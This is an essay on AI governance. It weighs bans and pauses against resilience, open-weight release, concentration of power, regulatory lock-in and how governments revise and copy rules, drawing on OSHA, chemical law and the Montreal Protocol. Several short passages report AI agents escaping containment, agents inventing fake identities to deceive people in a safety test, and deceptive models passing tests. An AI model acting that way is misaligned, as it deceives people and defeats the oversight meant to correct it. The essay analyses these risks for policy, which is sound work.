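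Scher and colleagues say that bans are not usually the best way to handle dangerous technologies. They make an exception for AI because they expect the hardest problems to appear only when it is so capable that humanity could no longer recover from a failure. They think even a 10% chance of extinction is unacceptable, and point out that the nuclear industry takes strict precautions against far less likely and far smaller disasters. They acknowledge that a ban would mean lost benefits, a lost American lead, possible leaks of secrets through inspections, losses to industry and investors, and some new routes to authoritarian rule.

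### Safety as a product of trials

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky attacked this kind of reasoning long before anyone applied it to language models. In *Searching for Safety* (1988), he called the demand for proof of harmlessness before use "trial without error". He argued that people learn what is safe mostly by trying things and dealing with what goes wrong, so forbidding risky trials also prevents much of that learning. Harm and benefit also often come from the same object. If a vaccine injures a few people but saves many more, blocking it does not make people safer overall. Wildavsky preferred resilience, the general ability to absorb and recover from surprises, to anticipation, which means guarding against particular dangers in advance. He accepted anticipation where people understand a danger well and know what to do about it.

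Superintelligence fits Wildavsky's scheme badly. Nobody understands it well, which for him is a reason to rely on resilience, but resilience requires a society that survives to recover. Anyone who applies his argument to AI therefore has to show that society will survive the errors.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor say they expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did. Their reason is that organisations adopt new tools slowly and demand more evidence of reliability before using them for anything important. In their example, a robot told to fetch paperclips as fast as possible might ignore traffic laws or steal the paperclips. Its owners would shut it down long before anyone put a similar system in charge of a factory.

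Narayanan and Kapoor reject nonproliferation, by which they mean policies that limit who can obtain powerful AI, including export controls, licences and bans on open-weight models. The knowledge needed to build such models is already widespread and the cost keeps falling, so enforcement would have to become more and more intrusive. A few permitted models would also be single points of failure. For example, when most computers ran Microsoft Windows, one worm could infect a large share of them. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather strengthen the places where an attack does its damage, with email filters, screening of orders for synthetic DNA and better-defended infrastructure.

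They also doubt that policymakers can use probabilities of catastrophe at all, because there is no record of similar events or precise model to derive them from. They call catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system causes disaster by acting against its developer's or user's intent, a "speculative" risk. They mean that the true risk may be zero and that further research could settle the matter. They compare it to an asteroid that astronomers gave a 2% chance of hitting the Earth until more measurements resolved the question.

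But delay has quasi-option value when research can resolve the uncertainty. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right to classify the risk this way, that is a reason to wait, provided researchers can settle the question without building the dangerous system. Astronomers could do so with an asteroid by watching it from a distance.

Toner, who generally favors experiment and competition, gives three answers to people who ask what else to do about black balls. First, if they are real, humanity is probably finished anyway. Second, too much AI safety work focuses on remedies for them without regard for how bad those remedies would be if there are no black balls. Third, many dangerous inventions are probably dark grey, meaning that the harm they do depends on the society around them.

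The MIRI proposal is in effect a reply to the first answer. Despair is premature because a halt might be enforceable, given that advanced chips are expensive, specialised and made by few suppliers. A defender of the halt could answer the second by comparing the two mistakes: an unnecessary halt wastes years, while failing to halt when necessary might lose us everything. That comparison holds only if the halt does not itself produce a permanent tyranny. The problem with the third answer is that people may not be able to tell a dark grey ball from a black one until they have drawn it.

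The speed of change is also a difficulty for Toner. Courts, professions and markets had decades to adapt to electricity and the car. Freedom to experiment may work less well if conditions change again before people have adjusted to the last change.

### The position after the advances of 2026

Narayanan and Kapoor have kept their view but stated more clearly where it might fail. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) is their reply to the writer Derek Thompson, who accepts their economics but thinks AI's dangers may justify banning some products. They argue that open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones, so restrictions can provide a few months' delay at most. If governments rely on restrictions alone, one cheaper training method could make them all ineffective at once. Yet they don't expect a smooth transition,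 because schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies are poorly defended. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that restricting access to advanced systems might help in the short run.

In July, Narayanan told a machine-learning conference that the framework is correct "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", such as recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) takes that possibility seriously but is "not particularly losing sleep over it". An August essay listed in Narayanan and Kapoor's *At a glance* reports early evidence from two case studies that AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research.

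In November, METR, an independent evaluator, estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores had improved as much in one year as they previously would have in two. It attributed 80% of the speed-up to AI assistance, "with substantial uncertainty". Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, notes that Anthropic commissioned the report and redacted the evidence METR had found most useful. In a stock-market filing quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI #193*, Anthropic warns that it "may imminently" meet its definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI.

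A doubling of pace inside one company is not obviously the discontinuity Narayanan has in mind, since hospitals and courts do not adopt new tools faster just because a laboratory speeds up. But Narayanan gives no figure at which the exception would apply, so the framework's defenders could keep treating each acceleration as normal. If companies withhold the best evidence, outsiders might be late to learn of a real discontinuity.

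### The facts in dispute

Much of this disagreement depends on whether small failures precede large ones, as they have so far. In *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”*, Moody (2026) counts three major incidents in which AI agents escaped the closed environments meant to contain them. In one, a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, agents invented fake human identities to deceive people. Nobody lost the ability to respond. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect this, but it doesn't refute Scher and colleagues, who cite misbehaviour by current models as evidence for their view.

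It matters more whether the small failures resemble the large ones. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a tool for predicting sepsis that seemed accurate in its maker's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do only once they suspect an infection. They use the case to explain why hospitals adopt AI slowly. It also shows that a system can pass its early tests for a reason that disappears in use, even without deception.

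A deceptive system would be harder to catch because, like a safe system, it would behave well in tests. Narayanan and Kapoor consider deception an engineering problem and say developers have an advantage because they can examine the system's internals. Scher and colleagues say those internals remain effectively opaque, and that nobody can predict with any certainty how a model will act in situations unlike its training. If they are right, people can learn rather little about a much more capable system from a long run of harmless failures.

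The two sides also disagree about whether institutions react. *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk*, written soon after President Biden's executive order on AI safety, took the order as a clear sign that society would take the danger seriously. After the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general opened inquiries. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) list these inquiries in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* and worry that talk of "rogue" agents will distract investigators from the decisions of the managers who designed and ran the system. By Moody's account, OpenAI seems to have known about another of the incidents for months before the public did.

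Officials can also act quickly when a company runs the model. Parekh (2026), in *‘All Together Now’ in AI*, recounts that in June the US government took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days. Congress is slower. As of May, Narayanan and Kapoor had seen no concrete federal action even on transparency and audits, which both camps support. This is a problem for Narayanan and Kapoor's strategy of resilience, which requires many agencies to pass laws, spend money and share information, whereas a ban may need only one order from the president.

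### Three ways to lose the power to correct

Open-weight release is the clearest case of an irreversible act, because nobody can recall the copies. Anyone with the skill can train away the safeguards, and the models can run where no company can shut them down. In *Import AI 467*, Clark describes a research prototype of a computer virus that uses open-weight models to infect machines and then runs on the processors it finds there.

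An irreversible release is not always harmful. If equally capable models are already available for download, another one changes little. Open models also let independent researchers look for faults. Narayanan and Kapoor cautiously favour open models because they spread power and help defenders. They acknowledge that this policy could unleash an uncontrollable superintelligence if their view of AI is wrong, so they want governments to be ready to change course. But a new policy would affect only future releases, because a government cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded. The first model that is clearly more capable than those already available for download therefore needs particular scrutiny. Offering it as a hosted service first would reveal some of its faults while the developer can still withdraw it.

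**Concentration of power** removes the people who could object to how others use the technology, even though the technology still works. Popper's test was whether citizens can dismiss their rulers without violence. Rulers have always needed soldiers, clerks and tax collectors, who could refuse orders. A state or firm with enough capable AI might need far fewer of them. Transformer's *Kimi K3 is no reason for China panic* reports a warning about "AI dictators" from the computer scientist Boaz Barak. He asks who would rule a data centre full of artificial geniuses, and thinks centralised control is a choice rather than a necessity.

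This danger is awkward for supporters of a halt. Scher and colleagues would give authority to an executive council whose first members are the United States and China. The coalition would include as many countries as possible, but only a few would have to agree to change its rules. It could therefore fix a bad threshold faster, but it could also change the rules on most members' research without their consent. Scher and colleagues think the risk of tyranny is still lower under their agreement than on the present course. That is plausible if one firm or state would otherwise win a race, but much less so if competition would have continued.

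**Dependence on AI that people can no longer oversee** would probably develop gradually, so a regulator would have no single decision to forbid. A company might let AI write its software, then let AI check the software, and after some years employ nobody who could do either. Each step can be sensible and easy to reverse even though the whole sequence is unwise and hard to reverse. According to Salvaggio, Anthropic said in May 2026 that Claude had written 80% of the code the company merged, so this concerns AI developers as well as their customers.

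Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to remain in control and to spend more and more of their work supervising AI. That forecast holds only if organisations keep paying for people who understand what they supervise. Requiring permission before an AI system is released does little to ensure this. It would be more useful to require hospitals, banks and power companies to keep the staff and procedures they need to manage without the system, and to practise doing so.

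### Does a pause keep options open?

Supporters of a pause say that governments will eventually lose the option to stop. Scher and colleagues expect that the longer governments wait, the more likely it is that chips spread beyond monitoring and AI research speeds itself up. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, would halt AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate. If China were determined to race regardless, Lifland would have the United States resume as slowly as it could without losing its lead. On this view, a government can lift a pause but cannot undo superintelligence.

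In a passage that Lifland quotes, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first and because AI's benefits are large. If a rival gained a permanent advantage, lifting the pause would not restore the earlier position. TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* reports that when American AI executives called for a slowdown in September, China dismissed it as a "Cold War tactic". That reaction gives some support to Amodei's claim that a pause is infeasible.

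Narayanan and Kapoor fear that controls would need constant tightening and become a permanent extension of government power. One of their examples also shows that controls on software can be reversed, at least where courts are independent and companies profit from the change. The US government once restricted the export of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer, but court rulings and executive action eventually undid the restrictions.

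Shorter delays are easier to agree on but gain little time. Amodei proposes a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a much more capable model to improve its successors. Lifland's modelling suggests this would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months, with wide uncertainty. Delaying one large training run by six weeks while other research continues would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days.

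Building the ability to pause is therefore a separate decision from pausing. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a coordinated slowdown, saying that society may need "the option to buy time". Ways to count chips and verify training runs would give governments that option, which they lack today, without committing them to use it. These tools would also give a would-be tyrant a better means of control, so it matters a good deal who holds them. Even so, developing them seems the better first step for anyone unsure which side is right, though it would not be enough if superintelligence were only a year or two away.

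### When permission should come first

Judging rules by whether mistakes can be corrected usually favours letting people act and fixing what goes wrong. It favours requiring permission in advance when the act could destroy the means of fixing it, and when trials that are smaller or can be withdrawn would not reveal the danger in time. The reviewer must also be able to learn something relevant before deciding. If no test distinguishes a safe model from a dangerous one, the reviewer can only guess, and the choice is between banning the model and accepting an unknown risk.

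Narayanan and Kapoor add that a restriction needs a stronger justification if it rests on anticipated rather than demonstrated harm, if it burdens people who would not cause that harm, or if officials impose it outside the normal process of government. They allow precautions that meet this higher standard.

These tests suggest requiring permission before a developer publishes weights well beyond anything already available, but not before an ordinary update to a hosted chatbot. Training and internal use are harder to classify. A company can normally delete a model it has not released, which is a reason to let the company experiment freely. That reason no longer holds if the model could escape, or could improve its successors faster than anyone can check them. Amodei would let the government block training and internal use that pose an unacceptable risk, under a defined administrative process.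 Lifland agrees, but expects the judgments to be contested because the science of risk assessment is so poor.

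## Why do early rules persist, and how quickly are they repaired?

Either requiring permission or not requiring it can be a mistake, and the history of other safety rules suggests that either mistake could last a long time. In 1971 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US agency for safety at work, adopted about 425 limits on chemicals in workplace air. Most came from a 1968 list drawn up by an association of industrial hygienists. According to ISHN's *OSHA* (2015), a trade-magazine report, 95% of the agency's limits had not changed since 1971. OSHA itself tells employers that many of its limits are "outdated and inadequate", and publishes stricter ones alongside them, but federal law does not require anyone to follow the stricter limits.

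This is lock-in, a state in which a choice persists because changing it has become too costly, whether or not it was right.

### Easy to adopt, hard to change

Industry opposition explains only part of why early rules persist. OSHA's *Chemical Management and Permissible Exposure Limits (PELs)* (2014), a notice asking the public for better approaches, lists hygienists, labour groups and the US Chamber of Commerce among those who wanted the exposure limits updated.

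Much of the trouble came from the procedure for replacing limits. Congress gave OSHA two years to adopt existing standards by a fast route. To change a limit since then, OSHA has had to show that the current one leaves workers at significant risk, that a new one would reduce the risk, and that employers have the technology and money to comply. In 1980 the Supreme Court struck down a tenfold cut in the benzene limit and placed the burden of proof on OSHA. The agency did not have to meet these requirements when it adopted the 1971 limits, which stay in force whenever a proposed replacement falls short.

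In 1989 OSHA tried to update its chemical exposure limits all at once. It tightened 212 limits and added 164 new ones, after discussing over 2,000 studies and surveying 5,700 firms. It estimated that the changes would prevent 683 deaths a year. Some industry groups sued, arguing that OSHA had covered too many chemicals in one rule, while unions sued because they thought several limits were too weak. As OSHA (2014) recounts, the challenges concerned only 23 of the 428 limits, but in 1992 a federal appeals court threw out all of them. The court wanted OSHA to justify the limit for each chemical separately and show that each industry could comply.

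OSHA then tried a smaller batch. It narrowed sixty chemicals to twenty and then to seven, analysed those for several years, and issued no rule. One reason was that workers' exposure to some of them had already fallen, so the estimate of 683 deaths may overstate how many deaths the old limits cause today. *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012), an audit by Congress's Government Accountability Office, found that OSHA standards issued between 1981 and 2010 took more than seven years on average, and as long as nineteen.

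How visible a mistake is also affects whether it gets corrected. OSHA based the old limits largely on immediate effects, such as irritation or poisoning. A worker who falls ill after twenty years of legal exposure may never learn why, while an employer knows what a new ventilation system costs. In drug and nuclear approval, the harm from being too strict is often harder to see, because nobody can identify the people a blocked product would have helped.

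### Protection for whatever came first

Once a company has bought equipment, trained staff and designed products to fit a rule, it has a reason to defend that rule, even against a better one. McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010) speculate in *Planned adaptation in risk regulation* that regulated firms want sound rules but want stable ones more. This would help explain why groups that spend heavily to fight new rules put so little effort into correcting old ones.

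An exemption for existing products gives incumbents a further advantage. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, companies had to notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) 90 days before they began making a new chemical. About 62,000 chemicals were already on the market when the reviews began in 1979, and they could stay there unless EPA showed that they posed an unreasonable risk. Stephenson (2006), in *Chemical Regulation*, told the Senate that EPA had required tests on fewer than 200 of them and had restricted only five chemicals or groups of chemicals in thirty years. Its reviews of new chemicals had led to some action on more than 3,600. A company with a safer substitute therefore faced a review that the maker of the older product had not.

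Before EPA could order tests to learn whether an old chemical was dangerous, it had to find that existing data were inadequate and that the chemical either might pose an unreasonable risk or was produced in large quantities with substantial exposure. Each testing rule took between two and ten years.

Asbestos shows how long a repair can take. EPA banned most uses in 1989, but a federal appeals court overturned the ban in 1991. Congress did not overhaul the Toxic Substances Control Act until 2016, when it set deadlines for reviewing old chemicals and removed a requirement that EPA choose the least burdensome restriction. In 2024 EPA banned the remaining uses of chrysotile, the only type of asbestos that companies still imported. On 19 November 2026 the court that had overturned the first ban dismissed every challenge to the second. *No Standing, Asbestos Ban Stands* (Gelman, 2026) calls the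 2024 ban the first asbestos ban under the act to survive an appeal. Scientists had long known that asbestos causes cancer, so the 35 years between the two bans were a delay in decision and change rather than in detection.

The 2026 ruling in *Texas Chemistry Council v. EPA* (Engelhardt, 2026) dismissed the cases because none of the challengers had standing, the right to bring the suit, so it does not show that the reformed law makes bans easier to defend. Two months earlier, the same court threw out EPA's 2024 rule on methylene chloride, an industrial solvent. According to *The East Fork Decision* (Bergeson, 2026), the judges found EPA's risk assessment arbitrary and inconsistent with the best available science. If they were right, throwing out the rule corrected an error. Courts that demand strong evidence catch some of an agency's mistakes but delay the repair of others.

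The deadlines have not worked well either. GAO found that EPA had missed most of them. In 2025, the agency was hurrying to complete six chemical assessments because a court had ordered it to (Borst, 2025, *EPA rushes to finish 6 chemical reviews by year's end*). In mid-2026, it still had to propose rules for fourteen chemicals (Beveridge & Diamond, *TSCA Mid-Year Update*).

### A law for the wrong machine

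Other rules survive because few people care enough to repeal them. The Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 was a bargain between record companies and electronics manufacturers over digital tape recorders. Manufacturers had to build in a system that blocked copies of copies and pay a royalty on recorders and blank media. In exchange, record companies gave up the right to sue consumers for copying music at home.

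The act covered machines designed or marketed mainly for recording audio, which left out personal computers. Winter and Bullock describe it as mostly obsolete almost as soon as Congress passed it, because people began copying music on computers instead. In 1999 an appeals court held that it did not cover an early portable MP3 player. The act remains law, and in 2020 another appeals court had to decide whether it applied to car stereos that copied CDs onto a hard drive. (It did not.)

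The mistake did limited harm, and amending the act would have meant renegotiating a deal between industries for the sake of machines that few people bought. AI laws with fixed definitions could easily go wrong in the same way.

### The Montreal Protocol

Governments have sometimes been much better at revising early rules. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty to protect the ozone layer, at first required industrialised countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s. In 1990 its members agreed to phase them out by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date forward to 1996. Developing countries had more time. In 2007 the members also brought forward the phase-out of HCFCs, the less harmful chemicals that had replaced many CFCs.

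The treaty requires its members to reassess the controls at least every four years, using reports from expert panels on the science, the environmental effects, and the technology and its cost. The technology panel includes engineers from industries that use the chemicals, who know when a substitute is ready. The members can then "adjust" the controls on any chemical the treaty already covers. They try to reach consensus, but if they can't, a two-thirds vote that includes majorities of both developing and industrialised countries is enough. An adjustment normally takes effect six months after formal notice and binds every member without ratification by national parliaments.

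McCray and colleagues mention the Montreal Protocol as an example of planned adaptation but did not study it. Other conditions also helped its procedure work. Few companies made CFCs, and some expected to profit from selling substitutes. A fund paid developing countries' costs, and limits on trade with non-members discouraged countries from staying out. Regulators could count the tonnes of each chemical and weight them by the damage they did to ozone. AI also has few leading developers, but there is no agreed measure of how dangerous a model is.

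Adding new chemicals requires an amendment that countries must ratify, rather than the quick procedure. In 2009, governments first proposed adding HFCs, substitutes that do not deplete the ozone layer but do warm the climate. They agreed in 2016, and the amendment took effect in 2019. Nearly all the adjustments have tightened controls, apart from exemptions for essential uses such as asthma inhalers, so the protocol offers less guidance on loosening rules that are too strict. No amendment could remove the CFCs already in the air, and scientists expect the ozone layer over Antarctica to recover only around 2066.

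### Do the usual remedies work?

Agencies often promise scheduled reviews of their rules. McCray and colleagues collected 32 American initiatives for revising existing rules and found only five that met their definition of planned adaptation. These programmes had committed in advance to reconsidering a policy from scratch and had gathered new evidence for that purpose. Six of the excluded cases were promises to review an agency's rules every two, three or five years, and the researchers could not confirm that any of these promises had been kept. Some agencies changed rules without learning anything new about their effects. The highway safety agency published studies of how its past rules had worked, but its staff knew of no case in which anyone had used them to adjust a rule.

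The five programmes covered air quality, aviation safety, the safety of drugs after approval, and nutrition standards for people and for animals. The air quality programme was the most developed. Congress requires EPA to review its standards for six common pollutants every five years, and an outside committee checks the agency's summary of the science before policy officials consider a change. For airborne particles, Congress also funded a ten-year research effort to inform the coming reviews. EPA had adjusted that standard three times since 1980. It shifted its focus from visible smoke to particles under 10 micrometres across, and later to those under 2.5, as studies linked the smaller ones to more harm. But EPA often missed the five-year schedule, and several reviews began only after lawsuits.

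Aviation has no such calendar. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates every civil aviation accident, and since 1975 it has been independent of the agency that certifies aircraft. It has issued more than 10,000 safety recommendations for all forms of transport, and the responsible authorities have adopted over 80% of them.

In all five programmes, the people who assess the evidence work separately from those who decide what to do about it. Outside pressure, often from Congress, generally created this arrangement. Officials had reasons to resist, since a rule that may soon change is harder to enforce, a reversal can look weak, and many agencies barely have the money to write new rules. But McCray and colleagues point out that if everyone regards a decision as final, nobody has much reason to pay for research into whether it was right.

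The survey was exploratory. Many of its cases came from asking lawyers and officials, and it did not measure whether the five programmes produced better rules than other agencies did. It is therefore stronger evidence that promised reviews fail than evidence of what makes them succeed. However, GAO's comparison of agencies gives some support for a legal duty to review. EPA officials said that the requirement to review air standards had helped them set new ones, and OSHA has no such requirement.

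**Sunset clauses** make laws expire unless legislators renew them, but they don't ensure that legislators learn how well the laws worked. Congress gave sixteen surveillance provisions of the 2001 Patriot Act an expiry date. In 2006 it made fourteen of them permanent, and the other two lapsed in 2020 when legislators failed to agree on a renewal. A renewal vote may depend on the politics of that month. A sunset clause is more useful if it requires an independent evaluation early enough for legislators to read it before they vote.

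**Rules triggered by stated conditions**, the if-then rules that Winter and Bullock favour, take effect only once someone establishes that the condition has occurred. The testing power in the Toxic Substances Control Act worked this way, and EPA seldom managed to use it because it needed information about a chemical before it could demand more. An AI law that allowed inspections only after an agency had shown a model to be dangerous would have the same defect.

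The European Union recently considered a trigger and decided against it. Its AI Act of 2024 was to impose detailed duties on "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, from August 2026. In November 2025, the technical standards companies would use to comply were still unfinished. The European Commission proposed amendments, called the Digital Omnibus, that would start the duties after it confirmed that standards or other guidance were ready, with a final date in case that never happened. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed on fixed dates instead. Stand-alone systems have until 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than planned. Systems built into products that already have their own safety laws have until 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. Companies can plan for a known date, but the duties will start whether or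 not the standards are ready.

**Leaving definitions to an agency** avoids the need for a new statute, but OSHA always had the power to change its limits. It lacked a duty to use that power, enough money, and a standard of proof it could meet for hundreds of chemicals. In 2024 the Supreme Court also ended the practice of deferring to agencies' readings of unclear laws, so American legislators now have to be more explicit about what an agency may redefine.

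### Easy to repair, easy to dismantle

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on the safe development of AI, on 30 October 2023. Among other things, it required companies training the largest models to report their plans and safety test results to the government. President Trump revoked it less than fifteen months later, on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The Commerce Department had proposed a regulation to make the reporting regular, but had not finished it by then.

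The revocation met Popper's test for error correction. The Republican platform had promised to repeal the order, and voters had peacefully replaced the government that issued it. But nobody had first evaluated what the order had achieved, so it was change without learning, in McCray and colleagues' terms. The revocation also removed the basis for the reports that might have shown whether the requirements were useful.

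An American agency has to do more than a president to undo its own work. The Supreme Court held in 1983 that an agency must give a reasoned explanation when it repeals a rule, just as it must when it makes one. This gives some protection to rules with a strong scientific record. Law360's *DC Circ. Preserves Biden-Era EPA Soot Rule* reports that a court kept tighter soot limits in place even though Republican states and business groups challenged them and the Trump administration asked the court to vacate them. But the protection is limited. Law360's *Top Enviro Policy Developments From The First Half Of 2026* (2026) lists the repeal of a key rule underlying federal climate regulation.

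Companies can revise their own safety policies faster still. In April 2025 OpenAI changed its Preparedness Framework, which sets out the safeguards it requires for dangerous capabilities, to let it relax those safeguards if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable protection. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a commitment in its Responsible Scaling Policy to stop training more capable models if it could not show in advance that its safeguards were adequate. It argued that it would not help to stop while less careful developers carried on, and that one company could not achieve some of the planned safeguards by itself. It also promised regular public reports on the risks of its models.

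### Telling correction from capture

When a rule becomes weaker, its supporters tend to suspect capture, meaning that regulators have come to serve the industry they oversee. Its opponents call the change a correction. Motives are hard to establish, but outsiders can usually check what evidence preceded the change, who made the decision, and whether anyone can still observe the results.

| Change | Evidence behind it | Who decided | What outsiders can observe afterwards |
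|---|---|---|---|
| Revisions of the US particle standard | Scientific reviews required by law | EPA, after outside scientists had checked the evidence | Air quality, through continued monitoring |
| Revocation of Executive Order 14110 | No evaluation of its effects | A newly elected president | Less than before |
| Postponement of the AI Act's high-risk duties | Late standards, but no experience of the duties in force | Elected legislators and national governments | Little until the duties begin |
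| Anthropic's 2026 policy revision | Over two years of using the policy | The company that has to follow it | The company's own risk reports |

The European delay is the hardest of these to classify. The standards were late, and enforcing duties that companies did not know how to meet would have taught regulators little. But the delay also gave time to companies that wanted weaker rules. The AI Act generally exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless their developers later change the design significantly, much as the 1976 act protected existing chemicals. A later start means more systems are exempt. The amendments did not postpone the separate duties for developers of general-purpose models, which began to apply in August 2025.

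Evidence alone does not rule out capture, because somebody has to interpret it. *Social Control of Technological Risks* describes an argument by the ecologists Ludwig, Hilborn and Walters that when nobody knows how large a catch is sustainable, political pressure pushes the official judgement towards optimism, and fleets overfish. AI companies and their regulators have similar room for optimism when a safety test is inconclusive.

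A series of decisions is better evidence than a single one of whether reviewers settled the outcome beforehand. EPA's air-quality reviews have led it to tighten some standards and relax others, which suggests that it did not. A process that only ever loosens rules deserves more suspicion, but the pattern isn't proof, because honest reviewers would also loosen rules repeatedly if the first ones were much too strict. The members of the Montreal Protocol similarly kept tightening controls that had started out too weak.

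### What should last

Congress wrote the duty to review air-quality standards into law but let EPA revise the standards. That division seems right for AI too. A statute could require incident reporting and access for inspectors, protect the independence and budget of the body that assesses the evidence, and set a deadline for its report. It could also let outsiders sue if the review is late, as EPA's critics have often had to do. Agencies could then change the specific requirements, such as which tests developers run, which safeguards they use and which numerical limits apply.

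Even the duty to gather evidence needs some flexibility. If Congress had written "visible smoke" into the Clean Air Act, EPA might have kept measuring the wrong thing. The law should require developers to report how their systems fail, and let an agency decide what they measure and how they report it.

The equivalent for companies' own policies is a lasting duty to explain changes. Under California's SB 53, signed in 2025, a large frontier developer can still weaken its safeguards, but if it materially changes its safety framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

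Sunset clauses work better for specific requirements than for the collection of evidence. A federal law that protected companies when they shared information about cyberattacks had broad support, but it still expired on 30 September 2025, at the start of a government shutdown. Congress revived it in November. A similar lapse in AI incident reporting would leave a gap in the evidence just when officials might need it.

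Frequent changes also make it harder for companies to plan. A developer that expects a safeguard to become optional next year may not invest in implementing it well. The Montreal Protocol set phase-out dates years ahead, which gave manufacturers time to build new plants. Officials could give similar notice of most changes to AI rules and keep a faster procedure for emergencies. Emergency measures would lapse after a short period unless they received ordinary approval.

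Legislators should also decide what happens if nobody acts. At OSHA the old limit stays in force, and under a sunset clause the rule expires. Legislators could instead let an independent body's proposal take effect unless they reject it. Congress used this method to close military bases between 1988 and 2005. A commission drew up a list, and once the president had approved it, Congress could reject it only as a whole, so individual members could not save the base in their own district. A review board for AI rules could work the same way, but companies would then have a strong reason to influence its members. The law would need to keep members from moving directly between the board and the firms they assess.

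## Do states and countries learn from one another's AI rules?

A government reviewing its own rule can compare the results with what happened before the rule existed and, if its neighbours have chosen different rules, with their results. US Supreme Court justice Louis Brandeis made the classic case for letting states try different rules in 1932, when the Court struck down an Oklahoma law requiring a licence to sell ice. In his dissent, he wrote that any state whose people were willing could "serve as a laboratory" for new policies "without risk to the rest of the country".

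Passing an unusual law does not make a state a laboratory. For other governments to learn from it:

- states must try rules that really differ;
- someone must measure the results in the same way everywhere;
- the comparison must separate the effect of the law from other differences between the states;
- legislators elsewhere must be willing to copy a success, whichever party thought of it.

Brandeis's remark about risk adds the further condition that the harm from a failed trial stays in the state that chose it. When all these conditions hold, even unpromising rules can be worth trying. Listokin (2008) treats policymaking as a search in which a government that can drop its failures and keep its successes should be more willing to try policies with uncertain results.

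### The temptation to let others go first

*Risk Taking and Reelection* (Rose-Ackerman, 1980) identified a flaw in the idea of states as policy laboratories. A governor who tries something new takes the blame if it fails, but every other governor can copy it if it succeeds. Politicians who want to be re-elected therefore have a reason to wait for another state to try first.

Callander and Harstad (2013), in *Experimentation in Federal Systems*, study this free-riding in a model with two districts. Each district picks a policy and decides whether to pay a cost *k* for an experiment, which succeeds with probability *p* and makes the policy worth 1 more. Both districts see both results, and each then keeps its own policy or adopts the other's. Suppose they want exactly the same policy:

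- A district on its own should experiment if *p* > *k*.
- If its neighbour is already experimenting, its own experiment helps it only when the neighbour's fails and its own succeeds, so it experiments only if *p*(1 − *p*) > *k*.
- Both districts would benefit from that second success, so for the two together the second experiment is worthwhile if 2*p*(1 − *p*) > *k*.

With *p* = 0.5 and *k* = 0.3, a lone district experiments because its expected gain of 0.5 is more than *k*. A district with an experimenting neighbour does not, because its own expected gain is only 0.25. Yet the second experiment would give the two districts a combined expected gain of 0.5, which is more than *k*.

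Districts that want different things free-ride less, since a neighbour's success is less useful to them. Together, they would still do best to experiment with policies acceptable to both. If a district's dislike of a policy grows with the square of its distance from the one it wants, and the districts' preferences are not too far apart, each should move its trial a fraction *p*(1 − *p*) of the way towards the other's preferred policy. That is a quarter of the way when *p* = 0.5. Callander and Harstad prove that each independent district instead picks a policy its neighbour will find unattractive, even if this leaves it somewhat worse off, so that the neighbour has to run its own experiment.

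Their remedy is a central government that eventually makes everyone adopt one of the policies the districts have tried. This forces an ill-suited policy on some districts, but the prospect gives each district a reason to develop a policy that could be chosen. Callander and Harstad call this a "policy tournament". In a 2015 Stanford Graduate School of Business article, Callander defends such federal guidance as "integral to having the laboratories working to their maximum effect". However, the districts have to experiment before the central government chooses, and everyone has to be able to see which experiments succeeded.

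### Do states copy results or parties?

DellaVigna and Kim (2025), in *Policy Diffusion and Polarization across U.S. States*, followed 602 policies across the 48 contiguous states from the 1950s to 2020. For every year in which a state had not yet adopted a policy, they asked whether adoption by similar states predicted that it would. Their index runs from −1, when similar states have been unusually slow to adopt the policy, to +1, when they have been unusually quick. They built one index for each kind of similarity, so the strengths are comparable:

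| States similar in | Strength in the 1970s | Strength in the 2010s |
|---|---|---|
| Location | 0.36 | 0.42 |
| Presidential vote | 0.10 | 0.48 |
| Party in full control of the state government | No consistent effect before 2000 | 0.64 |

These numbers are coefficients in a logit model, a standard method for estimating the odds of a yes-or-no event. A coefficient of 0.64 means a move from 0 to 1 on the index multiplies the odds of adoption by about 1.9. In recent decades, a state had roughly a 5% chance of adopting a given policy in a given year, so the same move would raise that chance to about 9%.

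Voters' opinions explain little of the party effect. When DellaVigna and Kim added survey measures of those opinions, along with migration between states, the coefficient for party control in the 2000s and 2010s fell only from 0.58 to 0.55. The expansion of Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, is an example of the party effect. The federal government offered to pay the full cost for newly eligible people at first and 90% later, but Republican states held back, even though a larger share of their residents would have benefited. Party had not predicted which states joined the original programme in 1966.

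DellaVigna and Kim also took 53 policies that economists had already evaluated and sorted them into effective and ineffective ones. Political party now helps predict the spread of both kinds. That is discouraging for Brandeis's idea, but it doesn't prove that results have no influence, because the sample is small and the data don't record repeals, where learning from failure would appear.

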